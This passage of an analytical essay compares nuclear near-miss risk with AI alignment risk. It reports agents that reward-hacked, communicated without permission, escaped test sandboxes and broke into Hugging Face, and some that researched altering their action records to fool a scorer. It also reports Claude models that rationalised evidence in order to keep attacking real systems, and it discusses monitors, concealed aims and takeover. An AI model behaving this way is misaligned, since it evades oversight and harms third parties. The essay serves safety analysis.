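A severe enough nuclear war would also leave few people to examine the record. Suppose that only a tenth as many analysts would be at work after a war as without one. Counting across all the ways history could have gone, the share of analysts who would look back on 81 clean years is

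*P* / (*P* + 0.1 × (1 − *P*))

where *P* is the chance of a clean record from the table. The result is 89 per cent for a yearly risk of 1 per cent, and 48 per cent for a risk of 3 per cent. Before this correction the record was five times as probable at the lower risk, and after it less than twice as probable, so the record becomes weaker evidence. Philosophers disagree about whether to count observers in this way at all. The effect would be strongest for a disaster that left nobody alive, as some AI takeovers might. Every analyst would then see a clean record, however high the risk had been.

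### How near the near misses were

A near miss is an event that could have become a disaster but did not, so its witnesses survive to describe it. Analysts who want more evidence than the number of years without nuclear war therefore study the occasions when nuclear use seemed close.

A list of near misses is not enough to narrow the range either, because someone still has to judge how close each one came to nuclear use. If there were ten, and each independently had a 10 per cent chance of ending in nuclear use, the chance that none would is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. If each had a 1 per cent chance, that chance is about 90 per cent. Over 81 years, these two assumptions imply yearly risks of roughly 1.2 and 0.12 per cent, almost the same range as before.

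Specialists disagree sharply about that. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that accidents are hard to avoid in anything as complicated as a nuclear arsenal, and that the organisations in charge have reasons to hide their mistakes instead of learning from them. The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas co-wrote a 2014 report for Chatham House, a London policy institute, using declassified documents, testimony and interviews. The report concludes that the world "has, indeed, been lucky", and that individuals prevented disaster on several occasions, often by disobeying protocol or political guidance.

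The French analyst Bruno Tertrais rejects this account in *“On the brink”—really?* (2017). He reviewed the alleged nuclear crises and technical incidents since 1945 and concluded that the people in charge of the weapons had, with rare exceptions, been prudent. He judged that the incidents ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant".

Johnson (2022), in *Counterfactual thinking & nuclear risk in the digital age*, gives a psychological reason to doubt such confidence. Once something has happened, people tend to think it was always likely, and they can make this mistake about peace as easily as about war. Johnson also thinks planners treat luck as negligible because they can't measure it. But people can also exaggerate how close a disaster came. A false alarm makes a better story if it nearly caused a nuclear war, so people who tell the story may say little about the safeguards that were still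 working.

### A submarine near Cuba

Historians have changed their minds about the Cuban Missile Crisis. According to Morgan's *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (2023), early accounts came mostly from Kennedy's admirers and colleagues, who described an American victory through brilliant crisis management. Later researchers described a dangerous draw that the two sides reached after miscalculation, a last-minute compromise and some good luck.

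The most striking evidence of luck concerns a Soviet submarine. On 27 October 1962, according to an account from George Mason University, Captain V. G. Savitskii ordered his crew to load a nuclear torpedo and prepare to fire it at a group of American warships, but he did not fire. Most accounts credit Vasili Arkhipov, another senior officer on board, though accounts differ about what he did and how close Savitskii came to firing. Kennedy could not have managed this danger because he did not know about it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Six Close Calls During the Cuban Missile Crisis* recounts that the Americans learned only decades later that the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes.

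The same blog post describes a second incident, in which an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace and American fighters took off to rescue it. The fighters carried nuclear anti-aircraft missiles, and because of the state of alert, the pilots could decide for themselves whether to use them. The U-2 got home and nobody fired.

Someone who shares Tertrais's view can accept these facts and still find them reassuring. The captain had a nuclear weapon and reason to feel under attack, but he held back. The pilots had the authority to fire but did not use it. Even if the torpedo had hit its target, governments would have had to make several more decisions before anyone attacked a city. The George Mason account itself calls the two leaders' shared aversion to war essential, though it says luck was indispensable too.

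The disagreement is about what would have happened with different people in the same place. The Soviet Union had sent four submarines, and Arkhipov was on one of them. The outcome was the result of a reliable safeguard if the officers on any of the four would have restrained their captain, but luck if it depended on Arkhipov being aboard. Historians can't test what a different crew would have done, so they have to argue from character, training and rules.

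Tertrais's case is strongest on deliberate decisions by national leaders, and the crises that Michaels collected also show leaders avoiding nuclear use. It is weaker on accidents at lower levels, because a prudent president can't restrain a submarine captain he doesn't know about. Even Kennedy's prudence is questionable. Stigler (2016), in *The Danger of False Peril*, grants that Kennedy may have overestimated the danger, but finds it sobering that a leader would begin a confrontation while believing the odds were so bad.

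The submarine story did not appear in English until 2005, so for more than 40 years English-language lists of near misses left out what may be the most serious one. The political scientist Andrew Bennett points out that secrecy will always make such lists incomplete, and that a fuller list could therefore help set a lower bound on the risk. This works only if the listed incidents really were close calls, which Tertrais disputes.

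### Why years without an AI takeover prove so little

An AI system that lacks the ability to take over will not do so, whether or not it is aligned. The absence of a takeover by such a system is therefore not evidence for or against alignment, just as events that fit both endings of *AI 2027* are not evidence for either ending. The 81 years without a nuclear attack are stronger evidence, because governments had the means to start a nuclear war.

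Existing systems do have opportunities for smaller misbehaviour, such as cheating on a test or breaking into a computer, so their conduct gives some evidence of how well aligned they are. Suppose, with invented figures, that a well-aligned model would misbehave in one run in 1,000 of a certain test, and a badly aligned model in one run in ten. One run with misbehaviour then multiplies the odds that the model is badly aligned by 100. A clean run multiplies them by about 0.9, so it would take about 44 clean runs to cancel out one run with misbehaviour. A clean run counts only if the model had the same opportunity to misbehave.

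In the summer of 2026 two leading AI companies disclosed breaches that were far more serious than cheating on a test.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. It ran them as largely autonomous agents in computing environments it believed were closed off. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents communicated without permission, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They also compromised some of OpenAI's research systems. An internal research model that OpenAI had never intended to release was mainly responsible.

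METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, all meant to be working alone, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack.

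METR found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers to their test, but believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Most of the attack seems to have been an attempt to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make that check, and the attack did not improve the agents' scores. Early reports, such as Fortune (2026) in July, had said that the agents were looking for the answers in Hugging Face's datasets.

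OpenAI traces the conduct to four patterns. Agents tried to get high scores in ways their developers had not intended ("reward hacking"), rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission, and adopted goals from one another. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. Some agents described the attack as unethical and left.

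METR's figures for agents and messages are more reliable than its account of the agents' motives. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them very long, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They inferred motives partly from the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but a model may not write down everything that influences it.

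Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. During a training run on 12 May, an agent left a message for other agents, and later that month an internal team noticed unauthorised messages and internet access. After an outage in early July, OpenAI's security team closed one gap and rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the agents' messages. The team did not know what those messages meant, and OpenAI restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents were communicating again. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

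OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". It locked away the model responsible and paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards high-scoring behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published its findings on 26 August. The company now requires automated monitoring of the chain of thought whenever its more capable models use tools in reinforcement learning or in tests. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity. In a technical report released the same day as the findings, OpenAI also plans stronger isolation of its research systems, a central process for handling incidents, and further alignment training, part of which rewards models for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible.

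### Anthropic's two explanations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The six runs made up three incidents, each with a different model and victim. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

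Each model reacted differently to signs that its target was real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility, but persuaded itself that everything was simulated and published malicious software that ran on 15 real computers. The third, an unreleased research model, concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and was somewhat reassured that the newest of the three had behaved best.

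Anthropic later withdrew much of this explanation. In a fuller assessment, it said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they had written. It now attributes the incidents to two forms of misalignment: the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and they pursued a narrow task recklessly.

Anthropic reached this view partly by running the models again from particular moments in the transcripts, sometimes with altered evidence. Historians can't rerun the Cuban crisis this way. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the researchers made it clearer that the environment was not a simulation, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model, whose restraint had looked encouraging, continued the attack in most of the reruns. Anthropic concluded that the model's original decision to stop "may have been a lucky outcome".

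With enough reruns, researchers can estimate how often a near miss would have ended badly, which Tertrais and Pelopidas cannot do for nuclear near misses. But the reruns are simulations, and Anthropic is cautious about how well they predict behavior on real systems.

The reruns also show that a low overall rate can be misleading. The overall rate was six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But when Anthropic built an artificial version of the Mythos 5 situation, in which the only solution lay outside the permitted limits, that model took a severely harmful action roughly 80 per cent of the time. Most of the clean runs were clean because they did not put the model in a similar situation.

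Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that Anthropic paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks, compared with two weeks at OpenAI. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the pause covered the riskier reinforcement learning environments, and that the company also suspended its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic added a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to confirm that every task is solvable and to spell out which targets are off limits. The UK AI Security Institute had already reported another incident on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests.

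### Caught in time, or recurring

The summer of 2026 can be read as evidence that the system of correction works. The failures happened while the damage was limited, and the companies published detailed accounts, notified the victims they could reach and changed their procedures. In Anthropic's artificial version of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took harmful actions roughly 30 per cent of the time, down from 80.

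Some experimental evidence also suggests that corrections matter. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments where it could get high scores by cheating. In simulations, the model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own scoring, and it behaved considerably worse than Anthropic's public models. Removing such environments from training therefore probably prevents some misconduct.

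The other reading is that the failures keep coming back. In February, Anthropic had already discarded three days of training on one model after noticing signs of reward hacking. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments. Mythos 5 still misbehaved, and Anthropic's checks before release did not detect misalignment this severe. OpenAI's repairs in early July held its agents back for only a few days.

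Some of these cases are better evidence of recurrence than others. A company can't learn from an incident it has not noticed, so the incidents that nobody found until July show that correction had not begun, rather than that it had failed. In a letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress noted that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months, and that nothing suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught it. The two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything either. Anthropic's first search also missed a fourth incident, from January, which was discovered in August.

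Both companies say better monitoring would have helped. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI was testing the monitors on an incident it had already studied closely. Anthropic ran a similar test on new monitors that review the chain of thought afterwards. They missed the Mythos 5 incident because they too accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Anthropic's separate system for blocking actions as they happen did catch the behaviour.

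Both readings can be right. If newer models misbehave in 30 per cent of tempting situations instead of 80, the rate has fallen by a factor of about 2.7, but the number of incidents will still rise if developers run enough agents to create three times as many such situations. It matters most how many of those incidents people notice in time, and there is little evidence about that. METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned fixes. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether a developer's countermeasures reliably address the causes of an incident, a review that could take weeks or months. It is a separate question whether the fixes would also work on much stronger systems.

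The damage was limited in large part because the agents were trying to pass a test. Some of OpenAI's agents researched ways to alter the records of their own actions, but METR found that they meant to fool the scorer, and they made little effort to hide from people. Their activity was also conspicuous, and it disabled one of OpenAI's internal services. Even so, OpenAI took more than two months from the first unauthorised message to connect its agents with the attack, and Anthropic took about seven months to find an incident in which a model had acted alone.

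## Whether work on weaker AI systems can prepare for dangerous ones

After the break-ins of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic could study what had gone wrong, change how they trained and monitored their models, and test them again. Governments can't prepare for nuclear war this way, because there is no mild nuclear war to learn from. AI developers will probably build, use and correct many systems before one is able to overpower humanity. This is the best reason to think that alignment is easier to prepare for than nuclear war. How strong a reason it is depends on the fifth premise of the first-critical-try argument, which is that lessons from earlier systems may not carry over well enough.

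### The cycle of testing and correction

Suppose a model is sycophantic, meaning it gives in to users who state something false. Developers can measure this by asking it factual questions while claiming to believe a wrong answer. They then train the model on examples in which it politely keeps to the truth, and test it again with new questions. They also check that the training has not made it worse at something else, such as mathematics or accepting a correction from a user who is right. If the results are poor, they change the examples and try again.

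AI agents can now run much of this cycle themselves. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak in other models with very little human help.

For the cycle to work, people must notice a failure, survive it, have time to respond, and find a fix that still works on later systems. These conditions hold to very different degrees in the nuclear and AI cases:

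| | Missile or warhead | Nuclear war | Existing AI model | AI able to take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do people notice the failure? | Usually, with instruments | Yes | Often, sometimes months late | Perhaps too late |
| Do they survive it? | Yes, though fallout harmed some | Many would not | So far | Not if the takeover is lethal; in any case they can't reverse it |
| Do they have time to respond? | Months or years between tests | Perhaps minutes or hours | Days to months | None once it has succeeded |
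| Does the fix carry over? | To similar designs in similar conditions | Unknown | Often, in tests so far | Disputed |

Weapons designers, much like AI developers now, could learn from failures that were survivable. They corrected the Mark 12A warhead after three disappointing tests, and after Castle Bravo they knew to allow for lithium-7. Such failures could still do harm. *Which Future?* (Nielsen 2026) reports that Bravo seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation. Decades of this work made warheads and missiles much better, but it gave nobody any practice at nuclear war. Progress on existing AI models therefore makes alignment a different kind of problem from untested nuclear war only if those models resemble the dangerous ones more closely than a missile test resembles a war.

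The cycle can also give false confidence if a correction hides a fault instead of removing it. A model might have 100 faults, 90 of which the tests can reveal. If developers keep correcting it until the tests find nothing, and every correction works, 10 faults remain. If one correction in five only teaches the model to behave well under test, 28 remain, but the developers see the same clean results.

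### Reasons to expect lessons to carry over

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, answered "AGI Ruin" in 2022 with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He objected that Yudkowsky often conflates the claim that alignment has to work on the first critical try with the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Christiano accepts the first claim and rejects the second. Nobody could fully test the first moon landing either, but its engineers had learned a great deal from earlier work.

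Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, argued in 2023 that lessons from existing AI systems would probably carry over to later ones. Yudkowsky thought that developers might reach dangerous AI through new methods that made their earlier alignment work useless. Pope replied that advances in capability have usually worked well with existing alignment techniques. If an automated search discovered a better design for a neural network, for example, developers could probably still train the new network on people's ratings of its answers. He expected each change to cause some engineering trouble but did not expect existing techniques to fail completely. He put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 5 per cent.

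Pope also disputed an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, yet humans today use contraception and crave ice cream. Yudkowsky takes this as a warning that training can produce desires that fit the training conditions but go wrong in new ones. Pope answered that evolution could not select against a craving for ice cream before ice cream existed, whereas developers can expose a model to a new temptation and train it not to give in. This is a good answer for temptations that developers can stage convincingly, but a real opportunity to take over is the hardest to stage, especially if the model can tell it is being tested.

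Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, made a different argument in 2025 in response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Their supplement compares testing an AI to making a co-worker the pretend dictator of a town to decide whether he should be the real dictator of a country. Barak thinks a better comparison is a series of promotions, in which AI systems start with an intern's work and move on to a manager's and perhaps a mayor's, with real consequences at each stage. For disaster to come without warning, they would have to hide their intentions perfectly at every stage while still making mistakes at everything else. Barak considers this very unlikely and expects increasingly large failures long before any could cause extinction. He doesn't assume that people would respond well to these failures, but he thinks that if humanity fails, it will have missed many chances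 to succeed.

Barak's argument depends on the order in which abilities appear. If, on an invented scale of capability, models can reliably conceal hidden aims from level 40 and take over from level 70, developers can study such models only below level 40 and will see nothing wrong between 40 and 70. But if models start to act on hidden aims before they are good at concealing them, people will see the growing series of failures that Barak predicts. The break-ins of 2026 fit his prediction better, since the agents made little effort to hide from people, though the break-ins are weak evidence about later models, which may be better at concealment.

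### Small steps between generations

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, an essay replying to the book, proposes that people may not have to align a superintelligence themselves. They could align an AI about as capable as a good human researcher, which would align a slightly more capable successor, and so on. No system in the chain would have to oversee one much smarter than itself.

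In the more modest version of this plan, the first AI only has to follow instructions reliably on research tasks that would take a person about a year. Developers then ask it to build a system that they can trust with two-year tasks. The essay suggests two ways the first AI could check a successor's work, even when that work is too hard for it to do itself. Many copies of the first AI could work together to check one successor, or they could give the successor problems whose answers they already know, such as forecasting events that have since happened. In time the systems would become trustworthy in a much wider range of situations. The essay calls this a "basin of instruction following" because a partly aligned AI would tend to produce a better aligned one.

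A simple equation makes the idea clearer. Let *e* be the size of a system's faults on some scale, and suppose that each generation passes on a fraction *r* of its faults and adds new ones of size *c*:

next *e* = *r* × *e* + *c*

If *r* is less than 1, the faults settle at *c* / (1 − *r*) wherever they started. With *r* = 0.5 and *c* = 1, a system that starts at 10 is followed by systems at 6, 4 and 3, and the series approaches 2. With *r* = 1.2 and the same *c*, even a system that starts at 1 is followed by systems at 2.2 and 3.6, and its tenth descendant is at about 32. Small steps are therefore safe only if inherited faults shrink with each generation (*r* < 1) and the total settles at a low enough level.

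The essay's main evidence that *r* could be low is that models trained to follow instructions on a narrow set of tasks, such as answering questions in English, also follow instructions about programming or in other languages. According to the essay, a model has already learned what instructions are from human text, so it needs only a little more training to follow them.

Readers objected that the plan assumes the first AI is trustworthy, when making it trustworthy is most of the alignment problem. One recalled an early experiment in which a simulated hand learned to look like it was holding a ball, because the people scoring it could not tell the difference. An AI rewarded for good alignment research might similarly learn to produce arguments that only look good. The same reader pointed out that Claude still cheated on programming tasks that take a person an hour, where a computer can check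 whether it tampered with the test. Nobody has an equally simple way to check whether a proposed change makes an AI's successor safer.

This is a strong objection to confidence in the plan, but the essay doesn't claim much confidence. It argues that Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning is compatible with a chance of AI takeover anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent. It also concedes that an AI might already be scheming by the time it can do hard research. The chain would then start from a system trying to make its successor worse.

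### Viking 1, Mars Observer and the Maginot Line

Yudkowsky replied to objections of this kind on 4 May 2026 in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. He says that developers have to learn enough from weaker systems, and that he never claimed they could learn nothing. He uses three historical cases to show how hard it is to learn enough.

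The Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to deteriorate. Its designers had expected something to go wrong eventually, so they had made it able to receive new software by radio. In November 1982 engineers sent an update to protect the battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. They never regained contact, so they could not send a correction. AI developers correct a model by retraining it or switching it off, and both would similarly fail against a system that could resist them.

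Mars Observer, an $813 million probe, went silent in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The most likely explanation is that a valve leaked small amounts of fuel and oxidiser during the 11-month flight, and that the vapours exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers knew the relevant physics extremely well and could test the parts in a vacuum chamber, but they could not reproduce 11 months of slow leakage without gravity.

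France built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along its borders, to avoid repeating the First World War. French planners left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they thought German troops would need at least three days to get through, long enough for France to send reinforcements. In 1940 the Germans got through before the French could respond, and France fell. It had no chance to rebuild the line with the gap closed.

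Yudkowsky imagines a French official who says a country gets more than one try at war, because its soldiers fight many battles and it can lose some of them. He calls this a fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that a whole must be like its parts. A shoe company can redesign a shoe many times, but its founders usually get only one chance to make the company succeed. Similarly, developers can run thousands of experiments on weak models and still have only one chance with a system that could take over.

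He is right about this, and most of his critics agree. But a project that people can't repeat may still succeed if they have repeated its parts often enough.

Yudkowsky's three cases all ended in failure, so they refute the claim that careful preparation guarantees success. They can't show how often it fails, because that would require counting the successful probes too. He himself writes that engineers' methods produce probes that "succeed more often than not", and Viking 1 had landed safely and worked for six years before the fatal update. A failed probe therefore shows that lessons from Earth sometimes don't carry over to space. This is still worrying, because a failure rate that a space agency can accept would be intolerable if each failure killed everyone.

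The Maginot Line is a more complicated case, because Yudkowsky mentions that some French war games had suggested Germany could attack through the Ardennes. The commanders had a useful rehearsal and ignored it. This supports the worry that people may not act on warnings, which Barak shares, more than the view that earlier tests can't give the right warning.

Yudkowsky also has an argument that is stronger than the examples alone. He thinks the change from a weak AI to one that could kill everyone is much larger than the change from a NASA laboratory to space, and that AI developers understand their systems far less well than NASA understood its probes. If so, developers should expect to do worse than NASA. His claim about understanding is convincing, because nobody who trains a large model can trace its behaviour the way an engineer can trace fuel through a valve.

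The claim about the size of the change is harder to assess, because a change matters only if it affects something that a system's behaviour depends on. A wristwatch, for example, keeps time in a foreign country, however unfamiliar the country is to its owner. A real opportunity to take over matters for an AI that would do so if its chance of success was high enough, but it might make no difference to an AI with no wish to take over. The disagreement about how well lessons carry over is therefore partly about what training puts into a model.

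In the discussion below the essay, the alignment researcher Sam Marks says the dispute is about quantities. He thinks there is some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe at each level of AI capability, and that work with weaker systems can reduce that chance substantially. This work includes alignment research, better defences against a hostile AI, and using weaker AI systems to do useful research. How much it helps depends on how long people have, how well they use the time, and how similar the weaker systems are to the stronger ones. Marks complains that Yudkowsky often explains how such work can fail but seldom addresses the best reasons for expecting it to succeed.

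An example with invented figures shows how both men could be partly right. If AI passed through five such levels, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, the total chance would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. If preparation halved the chance at every level, the total would fall to about 23 per cent, so the preparation would be extremely valuable but still far from enough.

Yudkowsky's final argument is that good engineers know which projects are beyond them. An aerospace engineer would refuse to design a contagious virus that made people immortal, because nobody has a good enough theory of what such a virus would look like. Yudkowsky thinks the same is true of building superintelligence with anything like modern methods. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Buck Shlegeris is quite sympathetic to the claim that everyone would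 die if somebody built superintelligence with techniques like those available today, but he notes that the book often omits the condition about today's techniques. That condition matters because developers work on weaker systems partly to find better techniques. Someone who accepts the claim with the condition still needs a separate argument that the techniques won't improve enough in time.

### An experiment on ten known failures

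The clearest recent evidence on whether fixes carry over comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. The researchers chose ten kinds of misbehaviour that existing tests can measure, including sycophancy, deception, jailbreaks, power seeking and reward hacking. For each one, they gave a team of five AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 a small open model with roughly two to seven billion parameters. The agents read the research literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on a single chip, checked the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

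Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result it closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that improves from 60 to 80 per cent has closed half of the gap to 100 per cent. Each kind of misbehaviour had three to five tests, and the agents had to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each test. This mean is zero if any test shows no improvement, so the agents could not succeed by concentrating on an easy test. A method that closed 60, 60 and 0 per cent of the gap on three tests would score zero, while one that closed 40 per cent on each would score 40, although both have an ordinary average of 40.

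The researchers then checked whether the gains extended beyond those tests. They had hidden one test for each failure from the agents, and the top method beat the original model on that test in all ten cases. They then used Petri, an automated tool that tests models in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and found improvement on almost every failure. The best methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. But when the agents had only one test to improve on, the gains did not extend to others, which suggests that developers need several different tests to find improvements that carry over.

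For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the humans 20 per cent.

The contest was unequal because the agents could learn from each result, while the people never saw how the ideas they submitted performed. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and picking the best of many noisy measurements exaggerates its quality. If 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average. The secret tests and Petri make it unlikely that luck explains the main result, but the comparison shows the benefit of repeated attempts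 at least as much as any advantage of AI over people.

Another experiment came closer to the plan in which each AI aligns a stronger successor. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data, and the best, with about 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65 per cent on a combined alignment score. The released version of Opus 4.8 scored 72 per cent after Anthropic's full alignment training.

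This result is encouraging about a single small step. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the researchers used Petri both to produce the score that Sonnet 5 was trying to raise and to measure the final outcome. The result is therefore weaker evidence of general improvement than the secret tests in the main experiment. The researchers also did not let the improved model build its own successor, so they could not observe whether faults shrink or grow over a chain of successors.

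### From known failures to unknown ones

The study was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title, which drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", describes the results more accurately. The agents have no score to improve if a failure is new, or too rare in weaker models for anyone to have written a test for it.

To test whether a method "carried over", the researchers trained a larger model with it and then measured whether it had worked. If it had not, they could have tried another. Developers facing a critical try would have to know that the method had worked before they gave the system a real chance to take over. The study shows that methods often still work after an increase in model size of up to 4.7 times. It can't show whether a model would still behave well once it could get away with more. Chen and colleagues also did not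 test whether the improvements last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which developers normally use to make models more capable.

New conditions can cause problems even when AI systems are no more capable. Anthropic reports that teams of AI agents working towards a common goal produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. Good results from testing agents one at a time would not have reliably predicted how a team would behave. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents picked up goals from one another even though they were supposed to be working alone. Researchers could discover both problems because neither was fatal.

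In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute consider cases where nobody can check the answer so directly. They argue that in most sciences, repeated testing eventually exposes mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. If AI researchers wrongly conclude that a powerful system is safe, they might discover the mistake only after deploying it.

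Their concern applies even if the AI isn't deliberately sabotaging the research. An AI that learns from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. It may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. For instance, a research agent might name the file for a secret test of scheming "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model taking it.

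Bowkis and colleagues also warn about adding up evidence that isn't independent. Suppose that three studies all find a system safe and each has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a thousand. But if half of each study's risk comes from one shared assumption, such as that the system didn't recognise the tests, the chance is at least 5 per cent. A shared fault in a missile force creates the same problem. It may be worse when copies of one AI model produce all the studies, because they share the same training and are likely to share blind spots.

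Bowkis and colleagues write that alignment lacks safe feedback loops. This is too pessimistic about failures such as sycophancy, for which Chen and colleagues found several loops that work, but it is true of the final judgement that a system would behave well if it could take over. The two groups don't really contradict each other, since Chen and colleagues say they chose failures with existing tests partly because flawed human judgement would then do less damage.

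The agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train. Some serious failures may take much longer to study because they appear only when a model has been working on its own for days, and researchers might need many such runs to see one. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where results are easier to measure. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) also raises the question of how alignment research can keep up when AI models are already helping to develop their successors. Automation speeds up both alignment and capability research, so it helps alignment only if it speeds up alignment research at least as much as the arrival of more dangerous systems.

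Chen and colleagues suggest a way to measure how well lessons carry over from one generation of AI to the next. Researchers could train a model to forecast the new failures in each generation, using only what they knew about earlier ones, and test it on generations that already exist. If the model missed most of the new failures, developers would have good reason to distrust their preparations for the next generation. If it did well, they would know that lessons had carried over between systems incapable of taking control, but they would still have to judge whether the same pattern would hold for the first system capable of it.

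## Emergent capabilities and tests that a system can recognise

Lessons from one generation of AI are harder to apply to the next if the next can do things that no earlier system could. Weapons testers rarely had this problem with a weapon already in service. The Air Force fired the same type of Minuteman year after year, and engineers learned something from each flight about the missiles still in their silos. An AI developer tests a model and then trains it further or replaces it with a larger one, so many of the results are about a system that is no longer in use. Unlike a missile, an AI model may also recognise a test and behave differently.

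### Sudden abilities and harsh scores

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. It argues that nobody could predict such an ability just by extrapolating from the smaller models. The usual example is arithmetic. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) reports that on one benchmark a model with 6 billion parameters got 1 per cent of the answers right and one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, but one with 175 billion got 80 per cent.

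Experts could also be wrong about why an ability was missing. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, did no better than guessing on a test of word meanings, even at its largest size. Its developers suspected that the cause was its basic design or the way they had trained it. Google's PaLM, which was about three times as large, later scored well above chance without the changes they had suggested.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that most of these jumps came from the scoring and not from the models. If a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability *p*, and the digits are independent, it gets all *L* digits right with probability *p* to the power *L*. An all-or-nothing score therefore stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply, even if *p* rises steadily:

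| Chance of getting each digit or step right | Chance of a perfect five-digit answer | Chance of completing a twenty-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 60% | 8% | 0.004% |
| 70% | 17% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 33% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model that gets each step right 70 per cent of the time would complete about one twenty-step task in 1,250, so it would probably score zero on a test with 200 such tasks.

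Schaeffer and his co-authors checked this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but used many more questions, even the small models did better than chance. They also found that over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities other researchers had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two scores, one that required an exact match and one that gave credit only if the model's top choice was correct. Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities.

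Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. They warned that exact matching could disguise gradual gains, and found that small models were assigning higher probabilities to the right answers while their scores stayed flat. But they couldn't tell from this at what size the scores would start to rise.

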